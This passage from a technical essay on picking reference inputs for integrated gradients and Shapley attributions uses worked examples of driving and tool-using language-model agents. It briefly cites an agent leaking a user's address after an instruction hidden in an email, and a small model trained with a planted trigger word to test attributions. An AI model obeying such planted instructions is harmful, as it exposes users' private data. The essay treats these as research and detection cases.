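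| Equal probabilities, 0.5 | Car at 50 m | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No braking, 0 | Empty slot holding (0, 0) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| No braking, 0 | Empty slot holding (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No braking, 0 | Car at 100 m | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the neutral decision is average braking, the method removes the ambiguity about filler values. An empty road never produces braking of 0.25, so the only realistic reference is a car at 75 m. With Hentschel's suggested bandwidth (0.05 here), empty roads keep only about 0.003% of the weight.

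But presence now gets no credit, because the neutral reference always contains a car and the explanation therefore covers only the car's distance. Expected gradients divides the same total of 0.55 into 0.45 for presence and 0.10 for the gap, because half of its references are empty roads. A user who reads the zero for presence as "it didn't matter that there was a car" would be wrong, since the agent wouldn't brake without one. Treating the vehicle as one feature prevents this misreading by giving it the whole 0.55.

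In light traffic, whether the car's presence appears to matter also depends on a technical setting, the bandwidth. If 90% of the slots are empty, average braking falls to 0.05, and the exactly neutral state is a car at 95 m. With that state as the reference, presence gets 0 and the gap gets 0.75, although having any car ahead is now unusual. The suggested bandwidth is again 0.05. An empty road's braking of 0 is only 0.05 from neutral, so empty roads keep about 43% of the weight after the correction. Presence then gets 0.39 and the gap gets 0.36. A narrower bandwidth would move the result back towards 0 and 0.75.

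Defining a neutral state as one where the agent doesn't brake brings back the original problem. Both versions of the empty road qualify, but they give the gap attributions of opposite sign. A car at the 100 m limit also qualifies, and using it as the reference assigns all the attribution to the gap. Using only recorded states doesn't solve this, because the records contain whichever filler the simulator's developers chose.

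A neutral output f₀ therefore fixes the total to be attributed. The total is F(x) − f₀ for all references whose outputs average f₀, and the user can state what that difference means. This improves on the average observation, whose output may not correspond to any decision of interest. But someone still has to choose f₀, and states with the same output can differ in every feature the explanation covers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* considers an explicit reference an advantage because it specifies the question being asked. A neutral output specifies the decision to compare with the agent's action, but not the situation in which the agent would have made that decision.

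## What is a neutral input for a language-model agent?

A language-model agent observes text: its instructions, the user's request, its own earlier steps and the results of any tools it has called. It acts by writing more text, such as a reply or a command for another tool. Studies usually explain the log-probability of the action, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes). Words can't be multiplied by fractions, so integrated gradients needs numerical versions of both the text and its absence.

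### From tokens to vectors

A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The reference is another list of vectors of the same length. Integrated gradients treats every dimension of every embedding as a separate input, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions for its embedding's dimensions, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) explains.

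The points along the path correspond to no text. The vector halfway between the embedding of "cancel" and a reference vector belongs to no word, and in a message of 20 tokens, all 20 are such blends at once. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) points out that these blends can be very far from any real word. Its method and the 2021 method both bend the path towards real words, but this makes them less accurate. The median completeness error was 30 to 110% for the 2021 method and 15 to 31% for the 2024 method, whereas the original paper on integrated gradients described 5% as achievable.

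The start of a straight path from zero can distort the attribution. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) asked what led the language model LLaMA-3.2 to predict the word "liberal". The gradient at the actual text highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave disproportionate credit to the earliest tokens. Language models tend to put heavy attention on the first tokens of a text, regardless of their content. When all the vectors were close to zero, this tendency outweighed everything else, and the gradients were large enough to dominate the integral.

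That evidence comes from a single example. Liu and colleagues also measured the length of each token's attribution vector instead of adding up its entries, so positive and negative entries didn't cancel out. *GrAInS* (2025), which used masked or zero embeddings as references, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. Anyone using the zero reference should still check where along the path the credit arises.

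*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a way to remove a token without blending words. It leaves the embeddings unchanged and gradually reduces the attention to the token in every layer. When that attention reaches zero, the model computes what it would have computed if the token had been deleted and the others had kept their positions. Attention is a weighted average, so if all tokens faded together, the reductions would cancel, as they did for the cars in an emptied scene. The paper avoids this by assuming that some token outside the faded text, such as the one marking the start of the text, always keeps its weight.

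### Zero, padding, mask and mean vectors

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text, but it doesn't correspond to any token, and neither does the mean of all embeddings. The padding token is a real token, but developers use it to bring texts to equal length and normally make the model ignore it, so a text made of padding is unfamiliar input. The mask token represents a word that is present but unknown. This meaning is clearer, at least for models such as BERT, which are trained to predict the words it replaces.

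Sinha Roy and Kundu compared mask and padding tokens by how close they bring the output to zero. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding. For 10 tokens they were 0.48 and 0.97, and for 100 tokens 0.07 and 1.12. The mask token was therefore close to neutral in a long text but not in a short one. Sinha Roy and Kundu's attributions also scored better than those of the 2021 method, but they had changed the path as well as the reference, so the scores don't show how much the mask contributed.

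Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, varied only the reference, comparing zero, mask, padding and mean references on tweets, film reviews and personal stories. Their model rates how strongly a text expresses agency, in the psychological sense of pursuing goals. They scored each reference by removing the words with the highest attributions, or keeping only those words, and measuring how much the model's output changed.

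The four references scored almost the same, though mask was the worst by a small but significant margin. Their outputs differed more clearly, with zero giving the lowest output at nearly every length and padding and the mean giving high outputs for long texts. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore chose zero. They also left the tokens that mark the start and end of a text unchanged, so these received no credit. For an agent, the equivalent would be to keep the markers that separate a user's message from a tool's result.

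The rule that a reference input should produce a near-zero output makes sense on a scale where zero lies between positive and negative agency. It fails for the log-probability of an action, which is zero only if the agent is certain to take that action. A user who followed the rule literally would pick a reference input for which the agent was already almost certain to take the action.

Most agents run on models that generate one token at a time, and these models often have no mask token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) notes this for GPT-2. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zero or padding as the neutral input for such models, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the models never learned to treat either as missing information.

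Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring randomly masked tokens in text, so its mask token does mean "no information at this position". They also say that the path from the mask to a word runs through states the model was trained on. This seems overstated, because the training they describe replaces whole tokens with the mask and doesn't blend the two.

### Words and sentences as references

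A reference can also be ordinary text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) recommends text that fits the context and could plausibly occur. In its example, the model continues a sentence about the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the reference describes Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. Sarah's description isn't neutral, but it is clear what Dave's is being compared with. The user can also supply a list of references instead of one.

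Filler text is harder to justify as neutral. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the tokens being explained with end-of-sequence tokens at the same positions, and describes its scores as support or opposition "under this reference". That qualifier is appropriate because a row of end-of-sequence tokens is itself an unusual input. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies how irrelevant context makes language models perform worse, so a paragraph about an unrelated subject isn't a safe choice either.

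The same paper distinguishes two ways to remove a passage inside the model. Suppose a passage gets 60% of the attention and the rest of the text gets 40%. Blocking attention to the passage raises the rest to 100%, while deleting only the passage's contribution leaves the rest at 40%.

### References inside the network

Researchers also apply path attribution to activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why neither zero nor the mean works consistently as a reference across layers. A layer's reference should be what the network computes from the previous layer's reference, or the attributions won't add up to the next layer's activations.

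The mean doesn't work as a neutral input because a layer's output at its mean input generally isn't its mean output, just as a policy's output at the average observation generally isn't its average output. Zero doesn't work for layers that use a sigmoid, a common function that turns 0 into 0.5. Apollo Research concludes that it doesn't yet have a principled way to choose a neutral input.

Other reference choices also have side effects. *LIG* (2026) tries using a token's own input as the reference when explaining what a layer computes at that token's position. This makes the token's credit to itself zero by construction, so the paper replaces it with a rescaled value from the zero reference. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space as the reference for vectors deeper in the network, where a space would normally have a different vector.

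*From Outcome to Representation* tests how much the choice of reference matters. Its method weights the gradient for each generated token by the finished answer's score, and integrates these gradients from a reference activation to the actual one. The researchers then amplified the components with the highest attribution scores in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on school maths problems had been 82.4%. Accuracy rose similarly, to about 84.5% with a zero or mean reference and 84.0% with random noise. When they weakened the components instead, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% with the zero and mean references, and only to 78% with noise.

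Noise is therefore a poor reference, while using either zero or the mean identifies components that matter. This doesn't establish that either one gives each component the right share of the attribution. Zero is easiest to defend for the sparse features the paper also studies, because a value of zero means the feature is inactive.

### The agent that gets an empty list

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to book Room 4 at 3 pm if nobody else has it. The agent searches the calendar, gets an empty list, [], and books the room. The empty list is its reason for booking.

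The table compares four replacements for the list. The probabilities are invented, and the agent's probability of booking after the real result is 0.95.

| Replacement for the empty list | Likely next action | Probability of booking | Difference | Contrast question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the result is deleted) | Search again | 0.05 | 0.90 | Why book now and not before the answer arrived? |
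| Mask tokens | Search again, ask the user or guess | 0.40 | 0.55 | Why book after this answer and not after an unreadable one? |
| "No results" | Book the room | 0.95 | 0 | Why book after [] and not after the same news in words? |
| A typical result (a meeting at 3 pm) | Suggest another room | 0.02 | 0.93 | Why book this room and not look for another? |

Deleting the reply and replacing it with the typical result give nearly the same difference, but they test different things. A careless agent that books after any reply, even one that lists a meeting, would also have a difference of about 0.90 under deletion. With the typical result, its difference would be 0 because it ignores the content of the reply. A user who wants to know whether the agent checked that the room was free therefore needs the typical result.

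Masking leaves the agent not knowing whether the room is free, whereas the agent learns from "no results" that there is no meeting. "No results" therefore contains the reason the user wants to explain, even though it may look like the most neutral of the four texts. It is more useful for testing the agent's sensitivity to wording. If the agent treated "no results" as a failed search and tried again, the difference would no longer be zero.

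If Room 4 is usually free at 3 pm, the typical result is the same empty list the agent received, so comparing the two explains nothing. The user then has to choose a typical result from the days when someone had booked the room. That result will also be longer, since [] takes up one or two tokens and a meeting may take thirty. Integrated gradients needs the same number of vectors at both ends, so the shorter result has to be padded again. It is simpler to treat the whole tool result as one feature and swap it in a single step, as with whole vehicles.

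The differences also depend on whether the user explains probabilities or log-probabilities. The gap between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02 looks negligible, but in log-probabilities it is 0.92, larger than the 0.87 gap between 0.95 and 0.40.

### How studies of agents represent a missing part

Research on agents mostly uses deletion. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal an agent's history to the model one piece at a time and record the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. They credit each piece with the increase in log-probability when it is added. The reference for a tool result is therefore the history up to just before it, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

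Within the most important pieces, the method scores each sentence by deleting it and by showing it to the model on its own. The test covered eight runs of agents using Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an agent leaked a user's address, and the method traced this to an instruction hidden in an email. Across the runs, all five human annotators had marked the top-scoring sentence in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for deletion alone. The annotators marked sentences they thought had influenced the agent, so the test measures agreement with people. The sentence method is of little use on an empty list, because only the brackets can be deleted.

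*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) compares revealing each piece of the history in turn with deleting it from the complete history. The two methods can disagree if the agent repeats what it has learned. Suppose the office assistant writes "Room 4 is free" before it books. Revealing the empty list could make booking much more likely, but deleting the list from the complete history may change little, because the assistant's note is still there.

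The effect of deletion also depends on what is deleted. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent sees and replays the run to find out what would have happened without that document among the candidates. Deleting the only document in a list would produce an empty list, which is very different from deleting the tool's whole message. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups deleting, replacing and neutralising an event together and uses the same symbol, ∅, for all three in its formula.

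Some studies remove more than a message. *AgentSHAP* (2025) removes a tool from the agent's tool set, so the agent can plan around its absence. *TACO* (2026) compares the context just before a tool call with the context after it, and cautions that this measures the value of making the call, not the value of the returned image alone.

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) rejects removal because it puts the agent in situations it wouldn't normally meet. He instead redraws a step from the agent's unchanged policy. Shah (2026) does the same in *Causal Agent Replay*, whose software can also replace a tool result. But if a step always comes out the same way, redrawing it changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero however decisive it was. Mahale calls this "the absence of a measurement". The calendar search has the same problem, since repeating it while the room is free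 returns another empty list.

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing references. Its agent answers questions about databases using a translator, a tool that turns structured requests into database queries. The agent sees the real names of tables and columns only in the translator's output. The paper compares the full agent with one that has no translator and one that has a simple lookup of those names instead, running each condition three times on 332 tasks.

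On one set of databases, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the translator seemed to raise the success rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with having nothing in its place, but the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with the lookup, it lowered the success rate by 18.3 points. Whether the tool appeared to help or hurt therefore depended on what replaced it.

How much deletion lowered performance also depended on what the model could guess. Without the translator, Gemini succeeded on 76.8% of tasks in another set of databases, but on only 22.2% after the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes. This fits the warning that a model keeps whatever it learned in training, no matter what is deleted from its context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) takes up this warning.

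Khoeurn and colleagues measured success over whole runs, not the reasons for a single action. None of these studies compares the attributions for one action when the same tool result is deleted, masked, replaced with "no results", or replaced with a typical result. Tests of reference choice on tool-using agents are lacking, and results from text classifiers are a weak substitute because a classifier, unlike an agent, can't search again when part of its input is missing.

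## How can a reference be tested, and what should be reported with it?

To test a reference, a user needs a check that a bad reference would fail. Completeness can't serve as that check because it holds for every reference, including the two versions of the empty road that give the gap's attribution different signs. Sarpong and Commey call checking completeness trivial for methods that satisfy it by design.

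Researchers have looked for stronger evidence by removing features and watching the output, and by building models whose workings they already know.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test starts from the observation and removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

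But a policy needs a number in every entry, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The replacement is itself a reference, and the test is biased towards attributions that use the same one. Suppose the agent brakes at 0.8 for a car 20 m ahead. If the replacement values are padded zeros, removing presence first lowers braking to 0, while removing the gap first sets the distance to 0 m and raises braking to 1. The best ranking therefore puts presence first, as integrated gradients does when padded zeros are its reference. If the replacement is an ordinary car at 50 m, removing presence changes nothing and removing the gap lowers braking to 0.5. The best ranking then puts the gap first, as integrated gradients does when that car is its reference.

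This always happens for a linear model. Replacing feature i with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. This amount equals the feature's integrated gradient from the reference r, so no other ranking can score better.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for a linear model, the best attribution method depends on how the test changes the features. If the test replaces features with zeros, integrated gradients is among the best methods. If it adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient is best, because the average effect of the noise depends on a feature's weight and not on its value.

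They also tried 11 replacements on image classifiers. They ranked over 15 attribution methods with the deletion test on more than 2,000 images, and the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. The insertion score mostly measured how quickly a method brought the classifier back to familiar inputs. An insertion test on a driving agent could have the same defect if it begins with an all-zero table and adds one coordinate at a time.

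A good replacement should remove information without producing strange inputs, and Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements did both. A realistic replacement can leave the information in place. For example, a classifier may recognise a husky by the snow behind it, but software that fills in the deleted background will paint more snow. Software that replaces a deleted car with whatever is likely given the surrounding traffic may put another car in the same place.

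The paper's own replacement is an image that makes the input to the network's last layer zero. It achieved a better trade-off, but the image differs from one network to another. For an agent, the reference would also still contain a decision, because the last layer's constant terms would favour some action.

Retraining the model after removing the features avoids strange inputs, and Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests. But a retrained agent has a new policy and may visit different states.

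### One decision or a whole episode

Anyone testing an agent must also choose between scoring a single decision and replaying the whole episode. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining its outcomes, such as total reward. In their road-sign example, the left and right turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length. Hiding the sign can change which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels, so a test based on distance would show no effect from the sign, even though it determined the turn. An earlier version of their work, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), likewise concludes that Shapley values of a policy explain the agent's decisions but not its performance.

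Beechey and Şimşek describe a test of outcomes in which the agent lacks the features only in the state being explained and follows its original policy everywhere else. A tester could also hide the features for the entire episode.

Hiding information from an agent for one step can have a very different effect from hiding it throughout. Suppose that full braking slows a car by 8 m/s² and that the agent acts ten times a second. If the agent fails to see the car ahead for one step, its braking drops from 80% of full braking to zero, but it finishes the step only 0.64 m/s faster than it would have. It can correct this at the next step, so the total reward hardly changes. If it never sees the car, it may crash. The crash would show that the agent needs this information to drive safely, but not how much the information contributed to a particular decision.

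Path attribution explains one output, so the matching test is to change one observation and measure that output. Replays are the right test for claims about performance.

### Reference values learned from the model

Researchers who write a function know how it uses each input, so they can use it to test a reference. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, used such functions to test references that an algorithm had learned. They divide a model's output into patterns, each of which contributes only when all its features are present. They define the correct reference as the one that produces the fewest patterns.

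For the function (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), the correct reference is (2, 3), because setting either x₁ to 2 or x₂ to 3 makes the product zero. At the observation (3, 4), the output is 1, and Baseline Shapley with this reference gives each feature 0.5. With the reference (1, 1), Baseline Shapley gives −1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, and explaining the same product takes four patterns instead of one.

For the braking rule p(1 − d), this definition selects p = 0 and d = 1, an empty slot with a full gap, which is a reason to prefer that description of the empty road to the other. But a reference that makes the formula simple may not match the user's question. For someone asking why the agent brakes harder than usual, the right reference is an ordinary car at 50 m, which this definition rules out.

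Finding the best values exactly would take exponentially many calculations, so the algorithm approximates them by penalising patterns with few features. On 100 random functions with inputs of 0 or 1, it found the correct reference value for 98 to 99% of the inputs, but the test was lenient because any value on the right side of 0.5 counted as correct. On a published set of functions, where the researchers could determine the correct value for 61 of 92 inputs, accuracy was 87 to 92%.

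Ren and colleagues also compared Shapley values with the known answers on functions built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. Their learned references gave the correct value for every input, while zeros did so for 83% of inputs and averages for 73%. However, they derived the answers from the principle of fewest patterns, which the algorithm also uses to learn its references. The result therefore shows that the algorithm finds the reference it is designed to find, but not that this reference represents absence in the sense a user cares about.

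Their evidence from real data is weaker. On census records, the learned reference made occupation more important than marital status for predicted income, a result they call "somewhat consistent with our life experience". But a model can contradict life experience, and one reason to explain a model is to find out when it does.

### XAI-Units and its zero reference

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide small tests for attribution methods, mostly using neural networks they built by hand. For most of the tests on tabular data, they obtain the true attributions by setting features to a reference value, which is zero by default. They chose zero because people typically consider it neutral.

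The benchmark therefore cannot show whether zero is a good reference. Suppose a model's braking score rises by 0.02 for every metre per second of the agent's speed, and the agent is travelling at 25 m/s. The benchmark's true attribution for speed would be 0.5. Integrated gradients gives 0.1 if the reference is an average speed of 20 m/s. That correctly describes the difference from average, but the benchmark would count it as an error of 0.4.

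One of the tests concerns features whose value of zero is important, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a nonzero attribution. But their formula defines the true attribution as the output minus the output after setting the feature to zero, so the "true" attribution of a feature that is already zero is always zero. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.000 on their handmade version of the test's model, even though it attributed nothing to the zeros that the test is about.

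The Boolean tests code false as −1 and true as 1, so zero is not a valid input. For a plain AND or OR, the researchers use either all true values or all false values as the reference, whichever gives the opposite output to the input being explained. For more complicated formulas, they provide no ground-truth attributions because they found a reference too difficult to define.

Some of the tests have answers that don't depend on a reference. In one, certain features raise every class's score equally, so they can't affect the classification. Integrated gradients correctly gave these features no credit in the handmade model, but it would with any reference, so this test can't help a user choose one.

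A test with language models is more useful. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". With a blank token as the reference, removing one token at a time gave that word all the positive credit in the more reliably trained version of the model. Integrated gradients gave it credit equal to only 4% of the positive total. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the method follows a straight path through meaningless word vectors, but they did not vary the reference to find out. A developer could plant a similar trigger in a driving policy and reject any reference that fails to reveal it. Passing would show only that the reference can expose this one trigger.

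### The impossibility theorems

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions can be useless for this purpose. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
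- The feature varies continuously near the observation, and at least some of the reference values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with any simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the observation and any number φ, there is a model that behaves that way near the observation and for which the feature's attribution is φ. The attribution alone therefore cannot distinguish between two possible local behaviours.

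Suppose a policy responds to only one feature, the gap, braking at 0.8 for a car at 20 m and at 0.5 for a car at 50 m. With the car at 50 m as the reference, the gap's attribution is 0.3. Another policy might behave identically up to 30 m but brake fully at 50 m because of a fault. The attribution is then −0.2, although both policies respond in the same way to a small change at 20 m. A third policy might match the first at exactly 20 m and 50 m but brake harder as the gap grows from 19 to 21 m. Its attribution is also 0.3, although its local behaviour is the opposite of the first policy's.

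Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. The rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, plus its lowest probability over all models with the second, is at most 1, which flipping a coin also achieves.

This worst-case result doesn't prove that attributions mislead for any particular trained policy, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. They considered simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Given a suitable range of references, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models.

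They then trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets, which covered wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish. For 20 examples per network, they varied each numerical feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted which way the output would move and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better, but not reliably.

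The theorem holds for every reference that meets the second condition, so switching between such references does not avoid it. In the experiments, using each feature's minimum as the reference generally worked better than using zero, which was the average after scaling. But results with both were often close to guessing, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance, without strong additional knowledge, which reference will suit a task.

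The theorem does not cover a reference inside the neighbourhood. For example, comparing a gap of 20 m with one of 22 m gives some information about small changes, but it no longer explains why the agent brakes at 0.8. Restricting the possible models also helps, since all these methods are reliable for linear models.

The theorem also doesn't prevent an attribution from answering the contrast question. An attribution of 0.3 correctly accounts for the difference between braking at 20 m and at 50 m, whatever the policy does at 21 m. For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly at nearby inputs. In the braking example, the policy brakes at 0.82 when the car is moved to 18 m and at 0.78 when it is moved to 22 m, so it brakes harder at the shorter gap.

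Direct evaluation requires a lot of computation when many features may interact. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. When the features can vary by 5%, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability.

### A working procedure

No score can select the reference, so a user has to justify it by the question being asked and then check how much of the explanation depends on it. The following steps do this for the braking agent.

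1. Write down the contrast question. Here it is: why does the agent brake at 0.8 and not as it would on an empty road?
2. Translate the reference back into a situation in the world. Here (0, 0) stands for an empty road, and the zero in the gap entry is only filler.
3. Record what the agent does there. It doesn't brake, so there is 0.8 to explain.
4. Inspect states along the path. Halfway, the presence flag is 0.5, so a trained network's slopes would be doubtful there.
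5. Check the sum. Presence gets 0.9 and the gap gets −0.1, which add up to 0.8 as they should.
6. Repeat the calculation with two other defensible references. One should describe the same situation in another way, such as an empty slot with a full gap, which gives 0.4 and 0.4. The other should represent a related question, such as an ordinary car at 50 m, which gives 0 and 0.3.
7. Report which signs and rankings survive. The gap's sign changes between two descriptions of the same empty road, so its separate attribution is an artefact of the filler. The ranking of presence and gap doesn't survive either. The car as a whole gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, so its positive sign does.

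When two descriptions of the same situation give different attributions, the user should withdraw the result or group the features. References for different questions can also give different attributions, in which case the user should report each answer with its question.

For this decision, a user could report that the car ahead raised braking by 0.8 compared with an empty road and by 0.3 compared with a car at 50 m. Nearby evaluations show that the agent would brake harder if the car were closer. The report shouldn't divide the 0.8 between the car's presence and its gap.

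### What the 2026 checklist adds and omits

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model and output, the definition and grouping of features, the reference, the treatment of absent features, the path or sampling method, and the mathematical properties the method satisfies. It also covers approximation error, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes.

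The checklist includes several items that the seven steps leave out. The number of samples and the random seeds matter whenever a user averages over references. The sanity check replaces the trained weights with random ones, or retrains the model on shuffled labels, to see whether the attributions change. This can expose a method that ignores what the model learned, but it doesn't show which reference suits the question.

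However, a study could complete all ten items without stating its contrast question or the model's output at the reference. In one worked example, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit model using 1,000 reference samples from the training data. In the other, they explain an image classifier using a blurred image and 200 points on the path, report the numerical error, and warn of strange inputs along the path. Neither example gives the model's output at the reference or repeats the explanation with a different reference.

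Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a failure only if researchers don't disclose the reference or present the result as the only correct one. This standard is too lenient for padded observations, because the filler still determines the sign of the gap's attribution even when researchers report (0, 0) as the reference.

Under the checklist, an insertion or deletion score can also serve as the measure of faithfulness, but according to the survey, these scores depend strongly on the replacement value. Researchers who report such a score should therefore name the replacement value and say whether it is the same as the reference.

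Studies of agents should also state which action or Q-value they explain and whether their test covers one decision or an entire episode. If the reference comes from recorded states, they should name the policy version and traffic conditions that produced them. They should also specify how the simulator fills empty slots, and whether it does so before or after scaling.

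## Is any reference principled when absence carries meaning?

Testing a reference requires assuming what a missing feature looks like, so anyone who calls one reference correct needs an argument for it. The axioms behind path attribution seem a good place to find that argument, because there are proofs that only one method satisfies them.

### What the axioms leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the economic version of integrated gradients to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Baseline Shapley generalises a rule by Shapley and Martin Shubik. In Sundararajan and Najmi's definition, a cost-sharing problem starts from zero demand, nobody's demand is negative, and the cost never falls when someone demands more.

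Sundararajan and Najmi use results from this literature to show that each method is the only one with a certain set of properties. Both methods are complete, give equal credit to interchangeable features, and give no credit to features the model doesn't use. When two models are added together, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the separate models. Changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change the attributions, a property called affine scale invariance.

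Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Baseline Shapley instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

These results hold for a given reference but don't determine which reference to use. For example, the axioms allow different attributions for (x₁ + x₂)³ at the observation (5, 1), depending on the reference. From a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. From (4, 0), both features rise by 1, and each gets 76.

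This is because the proof turns any attribution problem into cost-sharing problems by relabelling the reference as zero. For the braking rule p(1 − d), with an empty slot and a full gap as the reference, it replaces the gap d with e = 1 − d. Braking becomes p · e, which rises from zero at (0, 0) to 0.8 at (1, 0.8), and each input gets a share of 0.4.

Padded zeros need one more step because braking falls as the gap grows. The proof adds p + d to the rule, which gives a function that never falls. Integrated gradients attributes 1.9 of this function's change to presence and 0.1 to the gap. For p + d alone, the attributions are 1 and 0.2. Subtracting these from the first pair gives 0.9 and −0.1, as before. Both descriptions of the empty road therefore pass, although they give the gap's attribution different signs.

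The scale invariance axiom requires the reference to remain the same temperature when the units change, so it counts against treating the number zero as special. Suppose an output is 0.1 times the temperature in Celsius, and the observed temperature is 20°C. With freezing point as the reference, the attribution is 2, whether the software stores that reference as 0°C or 32°F. If a user with Fahrenheit data enters 0 as the reference instead, the attribution becomes about 3.8.

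### What could play the part of zero demand?

Zero demand is a good origin in economics because a participant can really demand nothing, whatever the others do.

The closest equivalent on the road is an absent vehicle. If the output is the delay that traffic causes, an absent vehicle adds none, so the empty scene is a natural origin. But no value of the agent's own speed or of the road's curvature means "no demand". And if the output is planned speed, the output on an empty road is large rather than zero.

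The same difficulty arises even when the inputs are literally demands. An agent that manages virtual machines may observe how much computing each customer wants. With no customers, no machines are needed, so zero demand is a neutral reference for the cost. It is not neutral for the agent's decision, which is whether to add or remove machines, because if ten are running for nobody, the agent has an excellent reason to remove some.

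### The reference as part of the question

If the mathematics doesn't supply a reference, perhaps the person asking for the explanation should. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports a finding from the social sciences that people explain an event by comparing it with one that didn't happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?"

*The Explanation Game*, by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, bases its method on this idea, using the contrast question to choose the references. If a program grades an essay B+, for example, the sensible comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

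Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which led to a rejection. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the applicant with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, those features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The change is modest, but someone who saw only the first explanation would think that three of the reasons for the rejection didn't matter.

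In psychology, *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) argues that after an event, people often work out what would have been normal by recalling similar events and imagining alternatives. In one example, Marty loves his aunt and tends to show emotion, yet he doesn't cry at her funeral. This may surprise an observer even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else at the funeral is crying. The observer has to imagine the contrasting case, in which Marty cries, because neither his usual behaviour nor that of the other mourners supplies it.

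Explaining an agent's behavior can also require a constructed contrast. If a car fails to brake for a child, it may not help to know that the car rarely brakes or that other cars didn't brake. People want to know why it didn't do what the situation called for. Norm theory describes how people find alternatives, but the ones they find may not be the relevant ones.

### When an absence counts as a cause

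Philosophers have long argued about whether something that didn't happen can be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner whose flowers die in hot weather while a neighbour fails to water them. With H = 1 for hot weather, W = 1 for watering and D = 1 for dead flowers, the rule is

D = H × (1 − W).

An overtaking agent can follow the same rule. Let s be 1 if there is a slow car ahead and l be 1 if there is a car in the left lane. The agent overtakes if s(1 − l) is 1. It observes a slow car and an empty left lane, so it overtakes. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both give the following attributions.

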